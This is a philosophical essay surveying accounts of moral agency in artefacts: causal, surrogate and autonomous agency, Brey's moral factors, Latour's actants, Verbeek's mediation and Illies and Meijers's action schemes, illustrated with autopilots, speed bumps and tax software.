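# Moral agency in artificial systems: causing, acting for others and acting autonomously

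## What it means to call something an agent, and a moral agent

An agent, in the broadest sense, is anything that can act. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists all use the term, but they disagree about what counts as acting. A moral agent, as philosophers usually understand the term, is a being that can judge right from wrong and act accordingly, that others expect to do so, and that is answerable for what it does. Philosophers traditionally applied the term only to human beings. Now that software trades shares, flies aircraft and carries out tasks on the internet, some philosophers want to extend it to artefacts, and much of the argument depends on which sense of "agent" each side is using.

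The sentence "the autopilot landed the plane" can mean several things. An accident investigator may mean only that the autopilot's signals moved the control surfaces, and that without them the aircraft would have come down later or somewhere else. A crosswind can make the same kind of difference. An airline manager explaining why the crew had their hands free means that the autopilot performed a task on the crew's behalf, which a crosswind does not do. A nervous passenger may mean that the autopilot did it by itself, which is ambiguous. He may mean that no human hand was on the controls, which can be checked against the cockpit recording. He may instead mean something no recording can establish, that the autopilot decided to land, as a captain might decide to land rather than divert, and that it deserves the credit.

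The distinction between these readings comes from Johnson and Noorman (2014), who use the automatic pilot as an example in *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency*. They point out that most automatic pilots take control only when a human flips a switch. Engineers could build one that takes over on a signal from another component of the aircraft, or when someone at a remote location intervenes, but people would still have chosen that arrangement. On their account, calling the autopilot an agent singles out one part of a larger system of people and equipment.

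### Actions and mere events

In a very broad sense, agency is "virtually everywhere", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry puts it, because anything that changes something else acts on it, as fire acts on a log. Most philosophers want a narrower notion, though they don't all draw the boundary in the same place. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts both people and dogs as agents because they perform acts. A tree is not an agent on his account, because its leaves don't grow as a result of anything it does as an act.

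What makes something an act? Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the question its best-known form when he asked what remains of my raising my arm once we subtract the fact that my arm goes up. A sleeper's arm can go up because someone tickled him, but he hasn't raised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes the answer most philosophers have accepted, which Donald Davidson worked out in a 1963 paper. Davidson held that an action has a "primary reason", a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair would make the trip sensible, but he went only for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is because the desire for a haircut, together with the matching belief, caused the trip, and the desire for a soda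 did not.

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, relies on the same contrast. John's body moves both when he drinks milk and when he blinks, but the drinking is an action and the blink is a mere event. We explain the drinking by his fear of dehydration and his belief that milk would quench his thirst, and the blink by the sand in his eye.

One event can be described in several ways. You flip a switch, turn on the light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under another description (flipping the switch). An unintended effect counts as something an agent did only where something it did was intentional. If nothing an autopilot does is intentional under any description, then on this view it never acts, and "the autopilot landed the plane" reports only an event in which it took part.

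Davidson himself raised the most serious of the view's well-known difficulties. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not let go on purpose. Some philosophers reply that the mental states must keep guiding the movement while it happens. Others reply that the movement must be sensitive to changing conditions, so that the climber would have adjusted his hands if the rope had turned out to be sticky. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify the "right way" for mental states to cause an action. Other philosophers reject the causal account and explain an action by its goal, or by the special knowledge that agents have of what they are doing.

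Another objection to the standard view is that it requires too much. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a bacterium is a minimal agent, because it is a distinct unit that regulates its exchange with its surroundings according to its own norm of staying in existence. They did not think artificial systems met this condition. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, replies that all AI systems meet it trivially, since their makers program them to pursue a goal. This reply seems too quick, because the condition as Longin himself states it requires norms that the system generates, and a goal set by a programmer looks like exactly what the condition was meant to exclude.

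Whether an artefact can satisfy the standard view depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Daniel Dennett holds that we can properly ascribe such states wherever doing so predicts behaviour well. On his account, there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to a computer. Most defenders of the standard view are stricter and require internal states that really represent the world. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems fail on either approach. Keshet (2026) disputes recent claims that language models are agents, or even moral agents, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*.

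### What makes an agent a moral agent

Brey finds no agreed definition of "moral agent" in the literature, but he does find three features that the existing definitions tend to share:

1. Moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong.
2. Others expect them to keep to moral standards.
3. They are morally responsible for their actions and accountable for the consequences.

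His example of the capacity for moral reasoning is a person who finds a wallet. She weighs moral and non-moral considerations (she could use the money, for instance), judges that handing the wallet to the police is the right thing to do, forms the intention to do so, and hands it over. Each step matters, because someone who accidentally drops the wallet outside the police station may produce the same result without any moral deliberation.

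In the second feature, expecting people to act morally means thinking that they ought to, not predicting that they will. We know that some people keep wallets they find, but we still think they ought not to. On Brey's account, responsibility follows from the other two features. Because people can act morally and we expect them to, we treat praise and blame as fitting responses to what they do. Young children, animals, adults who cannot tell right from wrong, and simple machines such as lawnmowers are not moral agents.

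Himma reaches a similar conclusion from two capacities that philosophers generally consider necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. The first is free choice. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you uncontrollably angry, you do not freely choose what you do next. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into abilities that a designer could try to check one at a time: having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, recognizing the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Even if an autopilot with a rule against descending onto an occupied runway detects occupied runways flawlessly, it does not follow that it has the concept "wrong".

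Brey's three features differ in kind. Moral reasoning is a capacity of the agent, whereas expectation is an attitude that other people take. This is why, in the closing pages of *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey can grant that intelligent machines might meet the expectation requirement fairly easily, and that some might come to deliberate morally, while regarding responsibility as the hardest feature to meet. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define moral agency more widely, without requiring responsibility. Semler counts at least eight meanings that philosophers have given the term, including having obligations, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent.

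### Being wronged, and being to blame

A moral patient is a being that one can wrong or treat well for its own sake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral agency, which concerns acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility, from moral patiency, which concerns whether an entity can itself suffer harm or otherwise warrant moral consideration. A newborn child is a patient but not an agent. According to Semler, most philosophers assume that every moral agent is also a patient. She sees no immediately obvious reason why that must be so, and does not build it into the definition. Her caution seems right, because including the assumption would settle by stipulation the substantial question of whether a machine must be capable of being harmed before it can be answerable.

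"Responsible" also has several meanings. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought that outcome about, and a storm can be responsible in this sense. An agent is morally responsible if it is a fitting target of praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry distinguishes both from another everyday use, in which "a responsibility" is an obligation, as when someone says that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one.

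Causing an outcome is usually only one of the conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry lists three: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them, and freedom to choose how to act. Suppose a faulty sensor leads an autopilot to descend too early. The autopilot is causally responsible for the descent, but on the ordinary view it neither knew what might follow nor chose freely. A technician who knowingly skipped the inspection may meet all three conditions. If nobody does, there may be a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems called for but no one is a fitting target. In Johnson and Noorman's examples, a hospital ventilator and a landmine each do something on someone's behalf but are only causally responsible for the result.

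### Why machine ethics needs the distinction

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines intended to follow moral standards. Its practitioners need a notion of agency to make their aim clear. They might want a machine that behaves in ways a decent person would approve of, which they can test by examining its behaviour. Or they might want a machine that makes moral judgements and is accountable for them, in which case they need to know what judgement and accountability require.

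*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that several writers use "artificial moral agent" in an undemanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, that raises no questions of rights or responsibility. In 2006, for instance, James Moor classed a safe autopilot as an "implicit ethical agent" and reserved "full ethical agent" for beings that can make explicit ethical judgements and reasonably justify them, such as an average adult human. This usage is fine in engineering, but Semler argues that readers may mistake it for the philosophical sense and credit the machine with a standing that nobody has argued for.

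### Johnson and Noorman's three senses

Johnson and Noorman wrote their chapter to distinguish three kinds of agency. An artefact has causal agency ("causal efficacy" in their terms) if it makes a difference to what happens. It has surrogate agency ("acting for") if it performs a task on behalf of someone, the principal. An entity has autonomous agency if it can think, decide and intend, and act accordingly. They divide autonomy into two kinds. Operational autonomy is working without immediate human control, as a refrigerator's thermostat does. Moral autonomy is freely choosing, for reasons, how to act, in the way that grounds responsibility.

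They hold that it makes sense to call an artefact a moral agent in the causal and surrogate senses. Their disagreement with Brey here is mostly one of vocabulary. By a moral agent in the causal sense they mean something that has a role in moral actions and outcomes, and they agree with Brey that such a thing bears no moral responsibility. They object to attributing moral autonomy to machines by analogy with humans. This attribution matters because they treat moral autonomy as the basis of both rights and responsibility, which the contrast between agents and patients treats as separate questions.

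Johnson and Noorman write that talk of artefacts as agents draws on "at least three" conceptions of agency, and there seems to be room for more. A cat stalking a bird does more than cause things, acts on nobody's behalf, and has no moral autonomy, yet many philosophers would say that it acts. Johnson and Noorman also call the conceptions "intertwined", since what artefacts cause affects what people can choose. For example, someone who deliberately launches a computer virus could not have done that harm without the computers and the network that carried it.

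In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon accepts causal agency and surrogate agency as unproblematic descriptions of what artefacts do. He rejects Johnson and Noorman's use of "autonomy", in both its engineering and moral senses, and thinks the word needlessly complicates the debate about artificial agents.

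## The first sense: artefacts as causes

Causal agency is the least demanding of the three senses because it requires only that an artefact make a difference to what happens. Johnson and Noorman are willing to call an artefact a moral agent in this sense when it makes a difference to moral actions or outcomes. A playpen qualifies because it helps parents keep a child safe, and so does a landmine, because it helps to kill and maim innocent people. Artefacts can also change a moral practice over many years, as computers have changed how much privacy people have.

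An antiseptic can be a moral agent in this sense, although it cannot tell right from wrong, and nobody expects it to behave well or blames it when a wound becomes infected. Johnson and Noorman suggest that using the word "agent" for artefacts draws attention to how much of human life depends on them, and so to the decisions about making and using them. They also think it helps people see that artefacts are far from inert or neutral.

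Some philosophers hold that artefacts are neutral. Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, defends the thesis that artefacts neither have nor contain values. He defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates someone's actions, and a gun endorses nothing. He grants that humans rarely kill with their bare hands, but still concludes that people do the killing. His view is compatible with artefacts having causal agency, because a thing can have effects without having values. Pitt is mainly arguing against the stronger claim, which he attributes to Langdon Winner, that some technologies embody the values of the people behind them.

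### The refrigerator

Johnson and Noorman hold that artefacts have effects only in combination with people. Their main example is the refrigerator in Johnson's kitchen. Its thermostat detects the temperature and signals other components to change state, so the food stays cold without her doing anything. One could describe the refrigerator as an autonomous agent working on her behalf, and it does make a difference to her life by keeping food that would otherwise spoil.

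But the refrigerator cools only while it draws current. The current comes through a socket and the house's wiring from a power station that Dominion Virginia Power maintains. The refrigerator is therefore part of a larger technological system, and it is also a system itself, made up of a motor, vents, wires and plastic shelves.

The refrigerator depends on many people. An electrician laid the wire to the socket. The power company's employees turn up for work each day. Johnson buys the food, opens and closes the door, and pays the electricity bill so that the company doesn't disconnect her. She can buy food that needs cooling only because shops stock it, and the shops rely on trucks and aircraft to bring it from far away. The refrigerator is therefore part of a sociotechnical system, which is an artefact together with the people, institutions and other artefacts it needs to work.

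Johnson and Noorman say that we have, by convention, drawn the refrigerator's boundary around the box of metal and plastic. This boundary is useful because we can point to a box, move it and sell it. But anyone who asks whether the box is an agent has already separated it, in thought, from most of what makes it work.

This argument supports a claim about function better than one about causes. A refrigerator works as a refrigerator only while many people play their parts, but it can have other effects without them. An unplugged one in an abandoned house can still fall through a rotten floor. A landmine can kill someone decades after the soldiers who laid it have died. Johnson and Noorman could reply that people designed the mine and put it there, which is how they explain the dependence of artefacts on humans. That reply saves the claim but reduces it to little more than the fact that artefacts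 are things people make and use.

People depend on larger systems too. Johnson and Noorman themselves write that a human pilot, like an automatic pilot, functions only as a component of a larger sociotechnical system. So the refrigerator argument alone cannot show that people are agents in a way that machines are not. Johnson and Noorman base that difference on moral autonomy instead.

### Programs of action

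The sociologist Bruno Latour (1992), in *Where are the missing masses?*, accepts that people and artefacts depend on one another in the same way. His title refers to the missing mass that some physicists look for because they think the universe contains too little visible matter to fit their calculations. Latour argues that artefacts are the missing mass of society, and that human beings alone are not enough to explain moral order.

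Brey explains the argument with a rule that cars must drive slowly through a crowded neighbourhood. A police officer can enforce the rule by waving cars down, a street sign can tell drivers to slow down, and a speed bump can force them to. Latour says that the officer and the bump carry the same "program of action", which is that cars in this street go no faster than 30 miles per hour. He calls anything that carries such a program an agent, or "actant". An artefact is a moral agent when its program enforces a moral rule, and its designers usually put the program there.

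The speed bump changes the driver's aims. According to the course platform FutureLearn's account of Latour's work, a driver who would have slowed down to avoid endangering people now slows to the same speed to protect the car's suspension. This matters if, as Brey thinks, moral agents act on moral judgements, because the bump makes the driver behave as morality requires even if the driver has not thought about morality.

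Latour applies the same analysis to people. When he fastens his seat belt because a light is flashing on the dashboard, he credits the result to "I, plus the car, plus the dozens of patented engineers, plus the police". In his view, as Brey explains it, agency always belongs to a network of people and things, and attributing an action to one member is a choice about where to focus. This is the central idea of actor-network theory, which Latour helped to found. Johnson and Noorman think the theory draws on causal agency but involves more, because each member's effects depend on the others.

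Actor-network theorists do not claim that machines think as people do or decide how they will act, according to the introductory note to a reprint of Latour's essay. Illies and Meijers (2014), in *Artefacts, Agency, and Action Schemes*, add that "actant" was a term for sociological analysis, not for ethics. A sociologist studying why traffic slows down may have good reason to treat officers and speed bumps alike, but someone deciding whom to reason with or blame needs to tell them apart.

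### The speed bump and the pothole

*The Moral Agency of Technology*, an unpublished 2004 workshop paper by Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson, proposed that agency requires causality and intentionality, but not a mind. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being directed at something. Powers and Johnson argued that a telephone is directed at human fingers, ears and speech because its designers gave it a function that involves them. On their account, a speed bump is an agent, but a pothole that slows a car just as well is not.

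On this view, as Brey reports it, we can explain why a car slowed down at a speed bump by citing the bump's purpose. A pothole has no purpose and only happens to slow cars down. The speed bump is also a moral agent, because it enforces a moral rule and its effects fall on moral patients. Powers and Johnson assigned responsibility for those effects to the people who gave the bump its function, above all its designers, and not to the bump itself.

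Brey agrees that a speed bump is directed at cars, but he calls this "derived intentionality", a term he takes from the philosopher John Searle. The directedness comes from human intentions. A speed bump has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own, so it is false that a car slowed down because the bump intended it to. The full explanation is that designers and traffic controllers intended cars to slow down, and so they developed and installed speed bumps. Brey seems right, because once we have named the people who had the intention, attributing another one to the bump explains nothing further.

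### Mediation and composite agency

In *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology* (2014), the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies in use shape how people perceive and interpret the world, and therefore what they decide. He calls this influence mediation, and it goes deeper than slowing a car.

Verbeek's main example is obstetric ultrasound. A scan presents the fetus in terms of features that indicate its health, such as the fold at the nape of the neck. The parents may come to see the fetus as a possible patient and, where abortion is available, to see a congenital disease as suffering they could prevent. The scan does not force anyone to have an abortion, but once scans exist, expectant parents have to decide whether to have a scan, and refusing is also a decision. On Verbeek's account, nobody explicitly wanted ultrasound to change how people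 think about abortion. Engineers did not even develop it for medical diagnosis.

Verbeek concludes that moral agency is "composite", arising only when people and technologies come together. He insists that this does not make the scanner a moral agent in itself. Johnson and Noorman reply that when Verbeek writes of things "contributing" to moral decisions, he means something very close to causal efficacy. This is a fair reading of the ultrasound case, because their causal sense already includes effects on how people think. But their reading leaves out Verbeek's more surprising claim that human beings don't have moral agency on their own either.

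To support that claim, Verbeek describes a patient with Parkinson's disease whose doctors implanted an electrode deep in his brain. His movement improved markedly, but he began extramarital relationships and spent too much money, and he did not realize how much he had changed until the doctors switched the device off. He was bedridden without it, and while it was off he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could turn it on again and be protected from his own behaviour. Verbeek says that this man's intentions came from a hybrid of human and technology. The case also fits a simpler description, in which the device altered his inclinations much as a drug might. It seems significant that he made this choice while the device was off, and that he took its influence into account.

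Illies and Meijers ask what kind of thing a composite agent is. Suppose a man shoots someone with a pistol. If the man and the pistol form a new unity that is a moral agent, it should have everything that moral agency requires, including the ability to reason about right and wrong. If they are only a pair, the reasoning belongs to the man, and so does the moral agency. The second description fits our practice, since we imprison only the man.

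Verbeek answers that a thing can shape a decision without being open to blame for it. He also thinks that moral reasoning, like intention, arises when people and things interact. The first point seems correct, but in making it Verbeek concedes that the man, unlike the pistol, is open to blame, which is much of what his critics wanted to preserve.

### Whether a hammer counts

Even writers who accept causal agency disagree about which artefacts have it. Johnson and Noorman include artefacts that operate apart from people, such as thermostats, and those under direct human control, such as a gun when someone pulls the trigger. Tollon presents a narrower version of their conception. Following a 2006 paper by Johnson, he reserves "agent" for artefacts that carry human intentions in their design, and he classes a hammer as a tool.

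He reasons that someone can use a hammer to perform a task, but the specification of the task is not part of the hammer. A hammer cannot perform or represent the task unless a person wields it. He contrasts this with a search engine. The user types some words and presses a button, and the program carries out a process that a human wrote into it.

On the wider reading, every artefact that affects what happens is an agent, including hammers, guns and bridges. This helps us avoid overlooking morally important objects just because they are simple. A gun in someone's hand, for example, can matter more to the outcome than most software does. But the word "agent" then no longer distinguishes one kind of artefact from another, such as a trading program from a hammer.

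We do learn something on Tollon's reading, but it no longer distinguishes artefacts by their causal role. A hammer contributes as much to driving in a nail as a search engine does to finding a web page, but the hammer has no built-in specification of its task. His version of causal agency is therefore partly about purpose, which brings it close to the second sense, acting on someone's behalf. Tollon treats the second sense as a special case of the first.

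It is also hard to say exactly where his boundary lies. Toolmakers give a hammer a heavy head and a flat face so that it will drive nails. If a telephone is directed at ears, as Powers and Johnson held, a hammer would seem to be directed at nails. Perhaps the test is whether an artefact can do its task without anyone handling it. A speed bump would pass and a hammer would fail, but a gun is difficult to place. Its mechanism is designed to fire a bullet once someone pulls the trigger, but a person still has to aim the gun. It would be odd if the gun's moral role depended on how we classified it.

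Unintended effects make the narrower reading harder to apply to moral questions. An ultrasound scanner would qualify as an agent because its designers built it to produce images. But nobody planned the effect that makes it so important morally, which is the new choice that parents face. Someone who looked only at the designers' intentions would miss this effect.

Martin Peterson draws a different lesson in an objection that Verbeek discusses. A mountain affects what climbers do and decide, but it would be absurd to credit the mountain with intentions. Peterson concludes that artefacts matter morally because their effects originate in human intentions, and that otherwise mountains would be moral agents too. Verbeek responds with the ultrasound case, where the moral effect did not originate in anyone's intention. This example shows that artefacts can matter morally in ways no one intended,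 but not that they differ from mountains in this respect.

### Earthquakes, events and hidden work

The mountain is also a problem for Johnson and Noorman. Their definition of moral agents covers only artefacts, so it excludes an earthquake that destroys a school. But their reason for calling artefacts moral agents is that they affect moral outcomes, and the earthquake does that too. One could answer that artefacts deserve special treatment because people can redesign them. That is a good reason for ethicists to pay more attention to school buildings than to earthquakes, but it is a fact about what people can do, so it gives us no reason to call the building an agent.

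Brey's main objection is that the causal sense, which applies "agent" to screwdrivers as well as to people, erases the difference between actions and mere events. That difference affects how we respond. If a stranger pushes you, you want to know why he did it, and his answer may change how you feel about him, whereas the wind has no reason for pushing you. Brey also thinks the causal sense damages our moral image of human beings, because part of what makes people special is that they form beliefs and desires and choose to act on them.

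He also points to a practical difference. You can argue with a police officer, appeal to her sense of fairness or threaten to complain, but you can only build, redesign or remove a speed bump.

Johnson and Noorman reply that the causal sense is a claim about influence, not moral standing, so calling a landmine a moral agent gives it no rights. They also warn that restricting moral agency to autonomous beings will make us overlook the role of artefacts in morality. Their first point is correct, provided that everyone remembers which sense is in use. The second does not follow, since Brey restricts moral agency in this way and still gives artefacts a detailed moral role.

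Brey doubts that people will keep the senses distinct. He predicts that if philosophers remove deliberation and responsibility from the concept of a moral agent, these features will become less central in our thinking, even about human beings. He offers no evidence, and chemists' talk of "cleaning agents" has had no such effect.

There is better evidence for the opposite confusion, in which people attribute human characteristics to machines. Illies and Meijers cite a study by Friedman and Millett in which 83 per cent of computer science students attributed some aspect of agency, such as decision-making or intention, to computers, and 21 per cent implied that computers were morally responsible for errors. These figures suggest that some readers will take "the computer is a moral agent" to mean more than that it has effects, although they do not show that the word "agent" caused the students'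 beliefs.

Johnson and Noorman themselves warn that if we describe a refrigerator as an agent, we may lose sight of the electricians, shopkeepers and power company employees who make it work. Lucy Suchman, whom they cite, calls this the "offstage" or "behind the scenes" activity without which machines do nothing. This worry is in tension with their reason for calling artefacts agents, which was to draw attention to human decisions about them.

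Both effects seem possible. If someone says that the navigation system sent a lorry down a footpath, one listener may ask who made the map, while another may think the explanation is complete. If the aim is to draw attention to the people involved, it would be safer to mention them.

### Brey's moral factors

Brey wants to keep the insight that artefacts shape morality while reserving "moral agent" for beings that can deliberate and bear responsibility. He proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or shape moral behaviour. People, animals, artefacts, natural objects and organizations can all be moral factors. Earthquakes are no longer a problem for the account, because a factor need not have reasons for what it does.

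He classifies moral factors along three lines:

- A factor is positive or negative, depending on whether it helps or hinders the upholding of a particular moral principle.
- It is intentional if someone meant it to contribute in this way, and accidental if it merely happens to.
- It is behaviour-oriented if it influences what an agent does, and outcome-oriented if it contributes to a result that we can evaluate morally, such as an injury.

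Oil on a road is a negative factor for safe driving. The factor is intentional if someone poured the oil there to cause a crash and accidental if it leaked from a lorry. The outcome-oriented category covers artefacts that affect outcomes without affecting how well anyone behaves. Brey's example is a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to some users at random, which is less just than a network that treats all users equally.

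The study of moral factors belongs to what Brey calls structural ethics, which analyses, evaluates and tries to improve whole arrangements of people and things. For instance, judging whether a camera system in a public square protects privacy would involve examining the operators, the rules they follow and who can enter the room where the images are stored, as well as the cameras and software. Individual ethics still deals with the deliberation and responsibility of persons. A structural analysis may lead to assigning responsibility, but only to human beings.

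The proposal's weakness is that almost anything can be a moral factor. Brey classifies contributions by their direction and origin but not by their size. If a car's warning light, a police check and a driver's own caution all lead her to fasten her seat belt, all three are positive factors, and the classification doesn't show which mattered most.

### Action schemes and second-order responsibility

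Illies and Meijers shift attention from what people do to what they could do. They define an action scheme as the set of actions available to an agent or group in a given situation, each attractive to some degree. An artefact can add or remove options and make existing ones more or less attractive.

Three kinds of context shape the repertoire. The physical context includes the agent's body and surroundings, the social context includes her role, the law and prices, and the intentional context includes her beliefs, desires and memories. The options that matter when she acts are the ones she believes she has. If a smartphone's owner doesn't know it has a torch, using the torch is not part of her action scheme.

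Energy-saving light bulbs illustrate the analysis. They were meant to reduce electricity use, but many people began to leave their lights on for longer. People had always been able to do this, but the new bulbs made it cheaper and therefore more attractive. Illies and Meijers use cases like this against Verbeek, who regards the unpredictable effects of artefacts as a reason to treat them as more than instruments. They argue that effects are hard to predict because the three contexts interact in complicated ways, and that politicians face the same problem when they try to influence people through laws or treaties. Neville Chamberlain, for example, misjudged which options attracted Hitler, and we can explain his mistake without supposing that the Munich Agreement was an agent.

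Tollon mentions action schemes in support of calling artefacts agents, on the ground that artefacts enlarge the range of actions open to us. He cites *Artefacts without Agency* by Illies and Meijers, who introduced the idea to explain the influence of artefacts without calling them agents.

The idea also lets them describe an extra kind of responsibility, second-order responsibility, which a person has when something she does now changes another person's action scheme later. The other person still has ordinary, first-order responsibility for what she chooses. A doctor who performs an ultrasound scan has first-order responsibility for its direct effects, such as alarming the parents. The doctor and the engineers who developed the device also have second-order responsibility for giving the parents new options to consider.

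Illies and Meijers do not regard second-order responsibility as a weaker kind. In *Oliver Twist*, Fagin is worse than Oliver, whom he trains to pick pockets, because he corrupts the options Oliver has to choose from.

Peterson and Andreas Spahn have objected that only actions have moral properties, so it is a mistake to call one repertoire of actions morally better than another. Illies and Meijers reply that philosophers also evaluate motives and character traits. They add that a trolley driver whose brakes have failed is in a morally worse situation if both her options would kill people than if she had a third that would kill nobody. This example is persuasive support for evaluating options even when nobody is to blame for them.

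A harder question is how to find out what an artefact contributes to an action scheme. Illies and Meijers discuss Pruitt-Igoe, a housing project for poor people that the architect Yamasaki designed in 1951. It had 2,870 apartments in eleven-storey buildings. There was so much crime that nobody wanted to live there, and the authorities demolished it after about twenty years. Some critics blamed its impersonal architecture, while others blamed poor construction, racial segregation and welfare laws that broke up families. Illies and Meijers suggest comparing different buildings whose residents are similar and live under similar laws. This is sensible, but they acknowledge that it would take many empirical studies. Until these are done, claims about how a building affects behaviour will often be guesses.

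### A speed bump on both accounts

Suppose a council installs a speed bump outside a school. On Brey's account, the bump is a positive, intentional and behaviour-oriented factor in relation to safe driving, because the council put it there to make drivers slow down. If it reduces injuries, it is also an outcome-oriented factor. The same bump may be a negative and accidental factor in relation to getting patients to hospital quickly, because it delays ambulances. Describing the bump this way raises design questions, such as whether the council could leave gaps in it for an ambulance's wheels or replace it with a crossing guard.

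Illies and Meijers describe a speed bump from the point of view of a driver, a paediatrician on her way to a night shift. Without the bump, she can drive slowly and perhaps arrive late, or drive fast and arrive on time. With the bump, she can still do either, but driving fast is less attractive because she might damage the car and arrive very late. If she has quarrelled with her husband and the car is his most precious possession, however, the bump may give her a reason to accelerate. Whatever she does, she is responsible for her speed, and the people who designed and installed the bump have second-order responsibility for changing the options of everyone who uses the road.

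The second description helps to explain why the same bump slows one driver and not another, which Brey's categories do not. Brey's account deals more easily with harms that don't work through people's choices. Suppose a cyclist who doesn't know about the bump hits it in the dark and breaks her wrist. The bump didn't change the options she thought she had. Brey can classify it as a negative, accidental and outcome-oriented factor. Illies and Meijers would have to treat the injury as a matter of first-order responsibility, and ask whether the council should have lit the bump or painted it white.

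## The second sense: artefacts that act on someone's behalf

A council that wants slower traffic outside a school can install a speed bump or pay someone to stand in the road. The bump causes drivers to slow down, but it also does a job the council could have given to a person. In the second sense of "agent", surrogate agency, the bump acts on behalf of the council, which is the principal.

The idea comes from relationships between people. In an example from Johnson and Noorman, an author asks a literary agent to find a publisher and negotiate the preliminary terms of a contract. The author can't write out instructions for the whole negotiation, because neither of them knows what publishers will offer. The agent has to rely on her expertise and her understanding of what the author wants. The author gives her authority to make decisions within certain limits. Lawyers act for clients in much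 the same way. The role also comes with duties that the client did not set. In some legal systems, as Tollon notes, lawyers may not represent a client whose interests conflict with those of another client.

Software now does many jobs of this kind. Tax software prepares a return from your figures, as an accountant would. Tollon's main example is share dealing. Customers used to telephone a stockbroker, who found a buyer or seller and made the trade. Now they type an order into a trading platform, and computers run the exchange. In cryptocurrency markets, a person may set a few parameters and leave a trading bot to do the rest. The trade has the same purpose as before, but no human specifies each step.

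Tollon also mentions automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when it detects an object near the front. He says it helps us to be safer drivers, and he cites research suggesting that it could reduce several kinds of crash. It is less clear that the system acts on the driver's behalf, because something can benefit a person without acting for her, as an antiseptic does. The driver may have her foot on the accelerator when the system brakes, and she may not know the car has it.

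### The triad of intentionality

A surrogate needs someone to build it and someone to put it to work. Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that whenever a computer system does something, a "triad of intentionality" is at work, consisting of the intentionality, or directedness, of the designer, the system and the user.

Tax software shows how the three fit together. Its designers use their understanding of the tax rules and of the program's future users to write a program that turns income figures into a completed return. The program is then "poised", in Johnson's word, to give certain outputs for certain inputs. She compares it to a mathematical function, because the designers fix how it transforms inputs without listing every output. The user has her own aim, such as paying no more tax than she owes, and sets the program going by typing in her figures. Johnson thinks the program's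 intentionality is latent until a user does this. She also denies that the program has mental states, including "intending to act", which she thinks comes from a person's freedom.

Johnson concludes that computer systems always act *with* people, even when they operate far from those people or many years later. She tests this on a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one it finds. The program learns which techniques work best on which machines, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it gets in. Johnson says this makes no difference, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to, and people who release a program they don't fully understand are taking a risk with other people's computers.

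This is a good answer to who should have been more careful, but it is less convincing as an account of a shared action. Johnson writes that the designer, the artefact and the user "acted as one". But suppose an engineer writes a program to help banks test their security, and a thief uses it to rob one. Both contributed to the robbery, but only the thief intended it.

### Computers as surrogate agents

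Johnson developed the comparison with human agents in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, a 2008 book chapter with Powers. They wanted to move the debate away from whether computers could become intelligent or conscious enough to count as persons. They thought this debate assumed a picture of moral agency in which an individual pursues her own interests and morality limits how she may do so. Lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers don't fit this picture, because in their work they pursue someone else's interests within the constraints of a role. Philosophers call the ethics of such work "role morality", and Johnson and Powers proposed it as a model for the morality of computers.

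They found that a user runs a program for the same reason a client hires an agent, which is to bring about a desired outcome. In both cases the person supplies information and expects the agent or program to stay within certain limits.

Human and computer agents also differ. If a human agent is careless or exceeds her authority, her client can sue her. Johnson and Powers inferred that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before deploying them. Human agents are also often responsible for finding out what they need to know, whereas a program's information depends on its design and on what the user provides. For example, an accountant who hears that you have had a baby may ask whether you have claimed the right allowance, but conventional tax software will display that question only if its designers included it.

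The proposal about standards is sensible, but the comparison is incomplete. A client can sue a careless accountant for failing to meet a standard of diligence, but cannot sue tax software for the same failure. Johnson and Powers recognized this problem and left open whether computer agents, their designers or both should be accountable.

In the summary of their chapter, Johnson and Powers said that the structural parallels between human surrogates and computers "reveal the moral agency of computers". Both later changed their positions. By 2014 Johnson, writing with Noorman, was describing the comparison as a metaphor. Powers wrote in a later paper that his position built on the joint work but departed significantly from it.

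### How much of it is metaphor

According to Johnson and Noorman, calling a robot vacuum cleaner a housekeeper leads us to think of it *as if* it worked for us as a hired person does. Such metaphors are useful because being told that a program is your agent gives you a rough idea of what it is for and how to deal with it. But they can also make us overestimate how much two things have in common, and Johnson and Noorman warn that tax software differs from a human accountant in important ways.

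Part of the comparison seems literal, though. If you file a return that software prepared, it is your return, and you owe the tax due on it, just as you would if an accountant had prepared it. The relationship is the metaphorical part. An accountant agreed to act for you, could have refused, and may betray your trust by selling your financial details. We can describe software in these terms only by pretending that it made an agreement.

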